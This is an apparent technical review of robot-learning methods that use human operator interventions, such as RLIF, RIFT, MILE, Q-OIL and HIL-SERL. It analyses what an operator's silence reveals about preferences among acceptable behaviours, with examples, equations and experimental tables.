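The best-controlled comparison found no benefit, though it didn't involve a human operator. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, had a simulated arm move a chess king between named squares. They trained one policy on demonstrations alone and another on the same demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts, then tested each in 1,000 trials. They ran this comparison with 1,000 demonstrations, where the robot succeeded 32% of the time, and with 10,000, where it succeeded 60%. Adding the successful attempts brought no improvement beyond noise in either case. Adding about 1,000 attempts in which a program took over whenever failure was imminent didn't bring a consistent gain either.

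The filtering formula suggests a reason. Copying can help only if the policy sometimes takes a better action and sometimes a worse one in the same situation, and the filter can separate the two. Kripner and Straka observed that their trained policies varied less than the demonstrators they learned from, which leaves less to select from. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a robot copied its own successes for 20 rounds, and its success rate rose at first and then leveled off, which also fits the formula.

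Almost all of these results are success rates, which don't show whether the robot is copying mediocre habits. If any plate that lands in the rack unbroken counts as a success, the dishwasher robot's success rate rises from 70% to 100% after one round of copying, but its share of clean placements rises only from 20% to 29%. To test the objection, someone would have to grade the placements where the operator stayed silent, both before and after retraining.

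## What silence reveals about preferences among acceptable behaviors

EIL and copying both let the dishwasher robot keep placing plates clumsily. A better algorithm could fix this only if the operator's log contained some evidence that clean placements are better, and one kind of operator leaves no such evidence.

### Swapping clean and clumsy

The perfect operator from the original dishwasher example values a clean placement at 10 and a clumsy one at 6, and intervenes below 5. A second operator also intervenes below 5 but thinks leaning plates drain better, and so values a clumsy placement at 10 and a clean one at 6. Both operators catch every drop and leave everything else alone, so they take over at exactly the same moments, however many plates the robot loads.

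Suppose the operator stays silent whenever $Q(s,a)\ge f$. The values of the acceptable actions can then vary in any way that keeps them at or above $f$ without affecting when the operator intervenes. If there are ten acceptable ways to place a plate, all 3,628,800 rankings of them fit the log equally well.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two hypotheses predict the same data, so collecting more of it doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's odds between two rankings stay where they were before the robot loaded a single plate:

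$$\frac{\Pr(\text{ranking 1}\mid\text{log})}{\Pr(\text{ranking 2}\mid\text{log})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{ranking 1})}{\Pr(\text{ranking 2})}$$

An engineer who reads such a log and concludes that the operator prefers clean placements is drawing on outside knowledge, probably of what people generally want from a dishwasher.

The argument covers only the timing of interventions, not what the operator does during a takeover. It also assumes that the threshold never changes, that the operator never misjudges a placement, and that a placement has no later consequences. All three assumptions fail in real supervision, and each failure makes it possible for silence to provide evidence of which acceptable behaviors the operator prefers.

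### A triangle of policies

Pronovost and colleagues extend the negative result to policies that act over many steps. They describe a policy by its *visitation distribution*, the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is then a weighted sum, $\langle d,r\rangle=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Its intervention rate is also a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the operator intervenes on action $a$ in state $s$. The visitation distributions of all policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides, usually in many dimensions.

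If the dishwasher robot faces the same situation with every plate, the polytope is a triangle. Its three corners are the policies of always placing the plate cleanly, always placing it clumsily, and always dropping it. Mixtures of these policies fill the rest of the triangle. The perfect operator interrupts only drops, so the intervention rate is zero along the whole edge between the clean and clumsy corners.

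Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum, the policies that minimize it always form a *face* of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge, a side, or the equivalent in more dimensions. Learning to avoid interventions brings the robot to this face but gives it no reason to prefer one point on the face to another.

How much this matters depends on how much the reward varies across the face. Pronovost and colleagues measure the informativeness of an operator's interventions by the largest difference in reward between two policies on it:

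$$\sup_{d,\,d'\in\mathcal{D}_{\min}}\ \langle d-d',\,r^{*}\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the face and $r^{*}$ is the true reward, which the robot doesn't know. A smaller difference means more informative interventions. If we treat 10, 6 and 0 as the rewards for the three placements, an operator who interrupts everything but clean placements leaves a single corner and a difference of 0. One who interrupts only drops leaves an edge and a difference of 4. One who never interrupts leaves the whole triangle and a difference of 10.

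Pronovost and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a point on the face suits every reward. If the rule picks the distribution $d_f$ and the face also contains another, $d'$, the two must differ in how often some action occurs in some state. $d'$ then beats $d_f$ under a reward that gives that action in that state 1 if it occurs more often under $d'$, or −1 if it occurs less often, and gives everything else 0. For example, a rule that picks "always clean" fails the operator who likes leaning plates. An even mixture isn't best for either operator, since each would rather have their favorite every time.

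The invented reward can look unfair because it may rate a drop as highly as a clean placement, even though the operator interrupts only drops. An easy fix is to subtract a large penalty from the reward of every action the operator interrupts. Policies that avoid interventions never incur the penalty, so their ranking doesn't change, and the interrupted actions become the worst ones. A more serious limitation is that the proof doesn't cover how plausible the troublesome rewards are. Few people want crooked plates, and an engineer with a decent guess about what people want can choose well most of the time. RIFT, the algorithm Pronovost and colleagues propose, takes its guess from the prior policy.

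They also prove that if the reward varies by at most $\epsilon$ across the face, every policy on it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best one there. This follows almost directly from the definition, and the engineer can't check the condition without knowing the reward. For an operator with an allowed gap $\delta$, though, we can work out a limit. A policy that avoids interventions loses at most $\delta$ at each step, so its total loss is at most

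$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^{2}\delta+\cdots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss can reach 100 times the gap allowed at a single step. The robot that dithers over the right slot reaches this limit. Each dithering step is worth 9.9 instead of 10, a gap of only 0.1, but a robot that dithers forever loses all 10. An operator can therefore be very strict about single steps and still rule out almost nothing.

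The geometry is idealized. It assumes that the robot could follow any policy, which real neural networks can't, and that the chance of an intervention depends only on the current state and action. An operator who watches for progress breaks the second assumption, unless the state includes recent history.

The analysis also assumes that the intervention probabilities are known exactly. A more realistic operator might interrupt 2% of clean placements, 5% of clumsy ones and 90% of drops. Only the "always clean" policy minimizes interventions, so this operator is perfectly informative by the formal measure. The operator's inconsistency makes the ranking possible to learn, but the engineer would need nearly 600 placements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

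### Ranking by the operator's mistakes

An operator who judges each placement with some random error will occasionally stop an acceptable one, and will do so more often the closer it is to their limit. Korkmaz and Bıyık build this into MILE by adding random error to the rule that the operator steps in only when the gap in value exceeds the effort $c$. With judgment errors of typical size $\sigma$,

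$$\Pr(\text{intervene})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Economists and statisticians call this a *probit* model.

Suppose the robot could have any of three habits in placing plates, with gaps of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the effort is 2. An operator with no judgment errors would never intervene. Other operators would intervene at these rates:

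| Size of errors, $\sigma$ | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1.0 | Gap 1.5 | Trials of each needed to tell the first two apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 0% | 0.003% | 2% | about 250,000 |
| 1 | 7% | 16% | 31% | about 180 |
| 4 | 35% | 40% | 45% | about 1,600 |

(The last column uses the same standard of 80% and 5% as before.)

When the operator makes moderate errors, a few hundred placements are enough to rank the habits. At a quarter of that error, the difference between habits almost disappears, and the engineer would have to wait for about 30,000 placements of the middle kind to expect a single takeover. Very large errors are also unhelpful, because the operator then interrupts everything at a similar rate. A careful, consistent operator is best for keeping plates intact, but their silence is almost useless for learning which safe placement they like.

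This kind of ranking works only if mistakes become more likely as behavior gets worse. The simulated operators that Luo and colleagues used for RLIF interrupt about 5% of acceptable steps by mistake, however good those steps are, so these interruptions contain no information about which acceptable steps are better.

Economists face the same choice of error model. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) studied how people decide when to stop looking through a list of options. They modeled that decision with a bell curve, as MILE does for takeovers. They rejected the slipping-thumb model, in which small errors are as likely as large ones, because neither intuition nor their data supported it. That is encouraging for MILE, but their subjects were adding up numbers at a desk, and an operator in the third hour of watching a robot may well make more slips.

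The operator's judgment errors also have to be of similar size for every behavior. Suppose the robot starts placing plates in a clean but unfamiliar way, with a gap of 0.5, and the unfamiliarity doubles the operator's error to 2. The operator interrupts this placement 23% of the time, but interrupts the familiar clumsy one, with a gap of 1.0 and an error of 1, only 16% of the time. Ranking by takeovers would wrongly rank the clumsy placement as better.

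### What MILE takes from a silent step

Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator must decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action, so the operator relies on a *mental model*, a prediction of what the robot tends to do in that situation. With the dishwasher robot's original mix of placements, the operator expects an average value of 5, whichever placement is coming. The chance of a takeover is therefore the same for all three placements, so silence cannot rank them. Silence becomes informative about a particular placement only once the plate visibly begins to lean, which counts as a new state.

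MILE avoids having to know any action values by assuming that better actions are more probable under the operator's own policy $\pi_h$:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)$$

A gap in value is then a difference between two log-probabilities, which a neural network can compute. One network represents the operator's policy and another represents the mental model. For robot arms, half of the training loss measures how well the two networks together predict when the operator intervened, and the other half measures how well the policy network predicts the corrections. After training, the engineer discards the mental model and installs the policy network on the robot.

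On a silent step, the policy network can reduce its loss by giving more probability to what the operator expected the robot to do. Silence therefore tends to pull the new policy toward the robot's old behavior, much as copying does. The pull is stronger where the model had predicted a takeover, because it gave silence a lower probability there. But the loss can also fall because the mental model changes. Perhaps the operator stayed silent because they expected the robot to do something better than it was about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık reduce this ambiguity on the physical robot by starting the mental model from the same three demonstrations of the robot's behavior shown to the operator. They still have to assume that people's expectations are accurate, which they list as a limitation.

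Simulated tests of MILE covered landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. After one round of training, with the same number of interventions for every method, MILE had the highest success rate on the drawer and the button. It tied with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the lander, and with RLIF on the peg. In a longer test on the drawer and the peg, MILE needed at most 10 attempts to match the success rate of the policy that had supplied the interventions, and then surpassed it. The tests favored MILE because the simulated operators used its own formula to decide when to intervene.

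In the physical test, a real person supervised a small robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The starting policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't do it. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods improved little.

Ten people then supervised the same task, with no instructions about how often to intervene. They were in control roughly 30 to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that always predicts silence and a neural network trained on earlier rounds without MILE's structure. Most participants also rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. The prediction results are reasonable evidence that the model captures when people step in. However, a model can predict takeovers well just by separating behavior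 that is going wrong from behavior that isn't. Nobody asked the participants which they preferred among the stretches they had left alone, so the study doesn't test whether MILE ranks acceptable behaviors correctly.

There is also reason to doubt that it would. Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ and $\sigma$ by hand for each task, choosing $\sigma$ to suit the scale of the network's log-probabilities and keep the predicted probabilities smooth. For the physical robot they used $c = 70$ and $\sigma = 100$, so the formula predicts a takeover 24% of the time even when the operator expects the robot to do exactly as well as the operator would. For the simulated lander they used $c = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, which gives about 0.1%. The errors that let silence rank acceptable behaviors therefore come from settings chosen for training, and nobody measured them in an operator.

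MILE also uses only the current state, so it can't represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot will recover. In the Q-OIL recordings, momentary action value was nearly the same when operators took over as when they stayed silent. If most operators behave this way, their small errors in judging momentary value won't reveal much about what they prefer.

### Different standards, or one that moves

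A group of perfectly consistent operators can also rank acceptable behaviors if some operators are stricter than others. Suppose 100 people each watch all three of the robot's habits, and their personal limits on the gap follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 7 will object to the habit with a gap of 0.5, 16 to the one with a gap of 1.0, and 31 to the one with a gap of 1.5, so the share who stay silent falls as quality falls.

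These are the same percentages as for one operator with moderate errors, and the engineer can't tell from the pooled log which kind of variation produced them. Caplin and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in their own model, where the random term could mean that people are vague about their standard or that they misperceive the options. The engineer needs different data in each case. Every placement reveals more about a noisy operator, but a consistent operator reveals their verdict on a habit the first time they see it, so ten consistent operators watching 1,000 placements still provide only ten thresholds.

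Ranking behaviors by the share of operators who stay silent assumes that people differ only in strictness. If some dislike crooked plates and others dislike slow loading, the share who object measures how common each complaint is. Strictness can also depend on the robot. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues interrupted the competent robot's successful movements more often than the weak robot's. Ranking by silence would therefore put the weak robot's movements first, though the difference may come only from what people expected of each robot.

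A single operator's silence can also reveal preferences among acceptable habits if something moves their threshold for interrupting, such as a change in the effort of taking over. If handing the controller to the very consistent operator from the table, with errors of 0.25, reduces that effort from 2 to 1, they will interrupt the three habits 2%, 50% and 98% of the time. About ten trials of each habit are then enough to tell the first two apart, instead of 250,000. An engineer could use this by randomly varying how hard it is to take over.

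The method doesn't work on a satisficer whose minimum standard doesn't change with effort. Their unchanged behavior would show that effort wasn't the reason for their silence, but not which acceptable placement they like best.

### Takeovers that come later

An operator can let an action pass and still have to intervene later because of it. If a leaning plate blocks the next slot, the next plate may fall, and the operator will catch it. Pronovost and colleagues therefore count an action as intervention-free only if it doesn't lead to an unavoidable takeover later. This gives the robot a way to tell clumsy placements from clean ones even when the operator has a fixed threshold and makes no errors.

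RLIF can learn this kind of ranking, since it trains the robot to avoid future interventions as well as immediate ones. The discount factor determines how much later interventions count. Korkmaz and Bıyık ran RLIF with a discount factor of 0.99. At 20 commands a second, an intervention 10 seconds later counts for 13% of an immediate one, and an intervention a minute later counts for less than a thousandth of a percent, so harm that appears only when the rack is full would have almost no effect.

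The resulting order reflects risk, which can differ from merit. Holding a plate still over the rack never leads to a drop, so it ranks above a quick, tidy placement that occasionally slips. The order also depends on the robot's weaknesses. Leaving room for a large pan is better than leaving none, but if this robot often drops pans, leaving room leads to more takeovers, so the robot learns to leave none.

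A ranking based on later takeovers can also disappear as the robot improves. Once the robot has learned to put the next plate in a different slot, the leaning plate no longer causes interventions. "Always clean" and "clumsy, then work around it" then both lead to no interventions, so the operator's silence doesn't distinguish between them.

### Satisficers in economics

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices. Satisficing interferes with that inference much as it does with reading an operator's log. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) starts from the point that someone who chooses one option over another may not have known that a better one was available. Course notes from Columbia University show that if nobody knows the order in which a person looked at the options, satisficing can explain any final choices. We only have to assume that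 every option met the person's standard and that they took the first one they saw.

The remedy is to record more than the final choice. Caplin and colleagues had 76 students choose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as arithmetic. The students could change their selection at any time, and the computer paid them according to what they had selected at a random moment, so it was in their interest to switch whenever they found a better option. Most students switched almost only from lower amounts to higher ones, and tended to stop once they had found an amount above a certain level. A fixed stopping level fitted about 86% of decisions when the arithmetic was simple and 78% when it was complicated, compared with 50% for stopping at random.

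Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, show what such a record can reveal about a satisficer. If the person selects one option and later switches to another, the second is better, and the first must be below their standard, because otherwise they would have stopped there. If they finally settle for an option known to be below their standard, they must have looked at everything, so that option is better than all the ones they passed over. But the record reveals how two options rank only if it shows that at least one of them is below the standard, because the person stops at the first satisfactory option and never compares it with another satisfactory one.

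A takeover resembles one of these switches. The operator replaces the robot's action with their own, which shows that the robot's action fell below their standard. An intervention log therefore contains something like the economists' extra data, and it also doesn't show which of the acceptable options a person prefers. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, suggests recording which options people look at and in what order. For a robot operator, an eye tracker could separate the crooked plates they saw and let pass from those they never saw, but it wouldn't rank the ones they let pass.

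Ranking satisfactory options requires a standard that moves, and in the students' case it did. These are the estimated stopping levels in dollars:

| Number of options | Simple sums | Complicated sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 6.36 |
| 20 | 11.18 | 9.95 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 10.84 |

A simple sum worth 12 dollars would usually end the search among 10 options but not among 40, while one worth 17 dollars would usually end both. Someone who couldn't do the arithmetic could still tell from this that the second sum was worth more. The inference assumes that the number of options changes the students' standard but not what the sums are worth to them. That assumption is safe for money but less safe for robots, because a change that makes the operator stricter, such as more fragile plates, may also change which placement is best.

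It can be hard to predict how a standard will move. In the model of optimal search that Caplin and colleagues derive, the stopping level doesn't depend on the number of options, but the students' stopping level rose with the number of options at both difficulties. An engineer who wants to use a moving threshold would have to measure how it moves.

A related theory explains thresholds by the limits of perception. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) drops the usual assumption that a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. If each plate in a row leans very slightly more than the one before, a person may see no difference between any two neighbors and still clearly prefer the first plate to the last. In this theory, a person prefers one option to another only when the difference between them exceeds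 a *just noticeable difference*.

Comparing two options that look the same with a third can show which is better. If a third plate is noticeably worse than the first but not noticeably worse than the second, the first must be better. An operator's silence can rank robot actions in the same way, with the operator's own best action as the third option. Suppose an operator tolerates robot placements worth up to 3 less than the best they can manage themselves. As a beginner with the controller, they can manage a placement worth 8, so they leave alone anything worth at least 5. After a month of practice, they can manage 10, so they leave alone anything worth at least 7. Robot placements worth 6 and 7.5 both pass in the first week, but only the better one passes a month later.

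Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* combines Luce's threshold with Luce's separate theory of noisy choice, much as MILE combines an effort threshold with errors of judgment. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue that just noticeable differences make it possible to compare differences in utility between people, which could help when pooling many operators. But a tolerance threshold would be a poor unit for these comparisons, because it reflects patience and the effort of taking over as well as eyesight.

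The person Luce describes can't tell neighboring plates apart, so asking which one they prefer would be pointless. A tolerant operator sees that the plate is crooked but lets it pass, and could state their preference immediately if the engineer asked.

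## Whether a policy can improve beyond the operator's tolerance

An intervention log gives no ranking of behaviors that the operator always lets pass, but a robot that learns from it might still perform better than the operator demands. Two easily confused limits could hold it back: the operator's *skill*, which is how well they do the task when controlling the robot, and their *tolerance*, which is how bad the robot's behavior can get before they step in.

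Many people can see that a shirt is badly folded but couldn't fold it well by steering two robot arms. Suppose two operators supervise robots that load dishwashers. One is clumsy with the controller, so their own placements have a value of only 6, but they step in on anything below 9. The other can place a plate perfectly, for a value of 10, but steps in only below 5. A robot that copies corrections learns placements with a value of 6 from the strict operator and 10 from the lenient one. A robot that only learns to avoid interventions has to reach at least 9 with the strict operator, but could settle at 5 with the lenient one.

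When a study reports that a robot outperformed its operator, "outperformed" usually means that the robot exceeded the operator's skill. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that the robot exceeded the operator's tolerance.

### RLIF and its guarantee

RLIF gives a reward of −1 just before an intervention and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues designed it this way so that the operator's skill would not limit the policy. They reason that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes right before a collision, and the car should learn to avoid that situation instead of copying the late braking.

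Their theorem limits how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible one. It treats the operator as two policies: a *driver*, which performs the corrections, and a *judge*, whose action values determine when to intervene. If $V^{*}$, $V^{\text{driver}}$ and $V^{\text{judge}}$ are the total rewards that the best policy, the driver and the judge would collect, then

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{robot}}\ \le\ \min\{V^{*}-V^{\text{judge}},\ V^{*}-V^{\text{driver}}\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

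The first term is the shortfall of the driver or the judge, whichever is better. In the second term, $\delta$ is the gap in action value that the operator allows, and $\epsilon$ is how often the robot acts differently from the driver or from the judge, whichever is more often.

With a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy's value can exceed 100. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$. An operator who allows a gap of 0.05 adds at most 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 1 point to the robot's shortfall. One who allows a gap of 5, only 5% of the maximum value, can add all 100 points. The guarantee can therefore become empty even if the operator isn't very lenient.

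Luo and colleagues derive a similar bound for DAgger, in which only the driver's shortfall counts, and infer that RLIF is at least as good. But a better guarantee doesn't ensure a better policy. In the proof, they also show that the robot's value is within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both the driver's and the judge's, so that term can be small only if all three are about equally good. When the driver is poor and the judge is good, which is where RLIF would be most useful, the term must be large and the guarantee is weak.

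### A poor driver with a good judge

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Luo and colleagues trained simulated robots under drivers of varying skill. In the table below, a score of 100 matches a reference expert on Hopper (a one-legged hopping robot) and Walker2d (a two-legged walking robot). Scores for the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen to a target angle, are success rates.

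| Task and driver's level | RLIF, judge picks the moments | RLIF, random moments | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Hopper, 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Walker2d, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |

On Hopper, with interventions from a driver at 15% of the expert's level, RLIF's policy scored 108 and HG-DAgger's scored 25. Cloning the starting demonstrations without any interventions scored 65, so the poor driver's corrections made HG-DAgger's policy worse than it would have been with no supervision.

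RLIF could exceed the driver's skill because the simulated judge was accurate and strict. The judge usually intervened when it valued the robot's action at less than 97% of the driver's. Luo and colleagues also varied the judge's accuracy on Walker2d. With the 20% driver, the final score was 34 when they trained the judge on data from a 10% expert, 67 for a 60% expert, and 103 for a 110% expert. With the best judge, replacing the 20% driver with an excellent one raised the score only from 103 to 109.

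The random interventions help show whether the judge's timing matters, because their own timing contains no information about quality. On Walker2d and the pen task, RLIF did far worse with random timing, so the judge's timing clearly mattered there. On Hopper with the 40% driver, random timing did almost as well.

The starting data may explain this. Luo and colleagues started RLIF on the Hopper task with 50 trajectories from an expert dataset. They gave every step in those trajectories a reward of 0, as if an operator had watched the expert without objecting. When interventions are random, the robot's own steps sometimes earn −1 but the expert's never do. That difference alone favors acting like the expert. Some of RLIF's success in these tests could come from good demonstrations rather than from interventions.

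Luo and colleagues varied how well the judge could evaluate actions, but they didn't report results for a judge who sees the faults clearly and lets them pass. A tolerated gap of 3% is fairly strict, but on a scale of 100 it is about 3 points, and the bound with $\epsilon=0.2$ would then allow a loss of 60 points. The policies did much better than that, so the bound is pessimistic for these tasks. These results don't show how RLIF would perform with a more lenient operator.

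A person supervised RLIF in two tests on a real robot arm, both starting from five mediocre demonstrations. In one, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds.

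These results show that a person's interventions can work as a reward. They are less informative about tolerance, because the person intervened whenever the robot seemed to perform suboptimally, which is a demanding standard. The tests also counted only whether the peg was in the hole or the cloth was open, so a robot that fumbled with the peg for four seconds scored the same as one that inserted it smoothly in two.

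### RIFT and more lenient operators

Pronovost and colleagues varied the operator's tolerance. Their simulated operator triggers an emergency stop when the robot's action is worse than the best one by more than $B$, which corresponds to $\delta$. For a simulated lunar lander, they tried $B=5$, $3$ and $1$. With their discount factor of 0.99, these thresholds allow worst-case losses of 500, 300 and 100. An attempt succeeds if it earns a total reward of at least 200, so the two looser thresholds may not rule out complete failure.

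RLIF did well when the operator was strict and got worse as $B$ increased. In a running task with a simulated robot called Half Cheetah, it learned to bounce up and down while moving slowly forward.

RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), their own method, keeps RLIF's penalty for interventions and adds a penalty for departing from the prior policy $\pi_0$. It looks for the policy that maximizes

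$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, as before, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities departs from another. The weight $\omega$ is small, only 0.001 for the lander. Avoiding stops therefore comes first, and closeness to the prior policy settles the choice among the behaviors that avoid them.

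The difference was clearest with the supervisor mentioned earlier, who stops the lander only for descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay in the air and never landed. Its behavior also varied a lot between training runs, as expected when many policies avoid stops equally well. RIFT learned to land because its prior policy was cloned from demonstrations of landings.

In a further test, Pronovost and colleagues delayed the emergency stops. With no delay, RIFT succeeded in 99% of trials and RLIF in 62%. With a delay of 32 steps, RIFT succeeded in 99% and RLIF in 1%. When the operator missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, RIFT succeeded in 95% and RLIF in 20%. False alarms reduced RIFT's success more. When they were so common that 99% of successful attempts would have drawn one, RIFT's success fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

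This is good evidence that RIFT can work with slow or inattentive operators. But a policy that works with so little operator input presumably gets much of its landing ability from the prior. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT won't raise the rate of interventions above the prior's, and will lower it if any are avoidable, but they don't prove that the robot will get better at the task.

All of the operators were simulated, and each judged actions either by an optimal policy's values or by a simple physical rule. Training took 2.5 million steps, so at 20 commands per second a person would have to watch for almost 35 hours. Nobody has yet shown that RIFT works with the number of interventions a person could reasonably provide.

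### Adding a reward for the task

Scores for task performance give a robot a clearer signal for further improvement than interventions alone. Q-OIL, HIL-SERL and $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ all use such scores, and they use interventions mainly to speed up learning.

In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues reward the robot only for completing the task, apart from a small bonus $b$ for every step on which the operator is driving. The operator's corrections are often mediocre, but early in training they lead the robot to success faster than random exploration does.

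The difficulty is that a robot could learn to collect the bonus by getting into trouble. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 per step, the highest value they tested, and a takeover lasts 20 steps. Seen from the step just before the takeover, those bonuses could add up to about 9, whereas finishing the task is worth only 1. To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two *critics*, networks that estimate action values, toward different targets:

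$$\text{task critic:}\quad r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$\text{optimistic critic:}\quad r+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{operator driving}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics use the task critic's estimate of future value. The bonus for a correction therefore doesn't raise the estimated value of the mistake that led to it. In a version with only one critic, performance fell as the bonus increased.

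A silent step gets neither a bonus nor a penalty, so the task reward and its discount determine how acceptable behaviors rank. With $\gamma=0.99$, a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37 and one 200 steps away is worth 0.13, so the robot prefers the quicker approach even if the operator would have allowed both. Bonuses become rarer as takeovers do, and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic. The operator's skill can still matter because the training objective also contains a small, fixed reward for imitating corrections.

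Four people supervised Q-OIL and five other methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. This contrasts with RLIF's own results, but RLIF may have failed here because it learns slowly, not because of the level at which it would stop improving. On three tasks with a physical robot arm and a single operator, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort.

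Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve pretrained vision-language-action models on two-armed robots. With Q-OIL, the robots put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the best competing method. They poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, but each method had only 10 attempts at pouring. The competing method had the same task reward, so the difference comes from how Q-OIL used the corrections, and the results don't show any benefit from silence.

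HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, gives the robot a positive reward only when a classifier detects success from camera images. Before the robot starts training, an operator spends around five minutes collecting about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one to train the classifier. Interventions carry no penalty. The system stores the operator's corrections with the demonstrations, which make up half of each training batch, and stores the robot's own steps as ordinary practice data.

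On tasks such as inserting memory cards and assembling furniture, HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation methods. For most tasks the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with a similar number of attempts and interventions. HIL-SERL also averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation methods. Operators rarely take over just because a robot is slow, so interventions alone would be unlikely to produce that gain in speed. Luo, Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the discount factor.

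Corrections still mattered a lot. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted a memory card successfully 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. Corrections enabled the robot to earn the reward, and learning from the reward allowed it to keep improving as the share of time under human control fell to zero.

Other researchers have had weaker results with HIL-SERL. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 84% on five tasks, with a human intervention rate of 54%. When they kept HIL-SERL's reward and learning method but had software provide most of the help, success rose to 90% and the human intervention rate fell below 1%. They also had the robot work without help for some periods, because too much help late in training deprives it of practice. A robot can evidently keep improving with almost no human interventions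 if it has a task reward, though here it still had help from software.

### Improvement without any interventions

The best evidence of improvement without interventions comes from $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, the laundry and espresso model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step gets a reward of −1 until the robot finishes, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. Amin and colleagues train a value function on these data to estimate how many steps remain.

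The value function can then grade the robot's actions whether or not anyone objected to them. Suppose it estimates that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 520. The robot has used 50 steps to get 80 steps closer to the end, a gain of 30. If the second estimate were 580, the robot would have lost 30. Such a gain or loss is called an *advantage*. Amin and colleagues label actions "Advantage: positive" if their advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. They train the model on all of these actions, then prompt it for positive ones when the robot is deployed. Corrections always get the positive label, so the method still relies on the operator's skill.

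The robot folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections. Its success rate rose above 90% in the first round. The second round mainly made it faster, and successful folds per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. In a separate test, a fold counted as a success only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, also without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

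The robot could improve without anyone taking over, so these gains can't have come from avoiding interventions. But people still had to judge the results, and a success label also has a threshold. In the coffee task that Teegavarapu and colleagues used, pouring half of the beans into the beaker counted as success, so an attempt that poured every bean would have received the same label.

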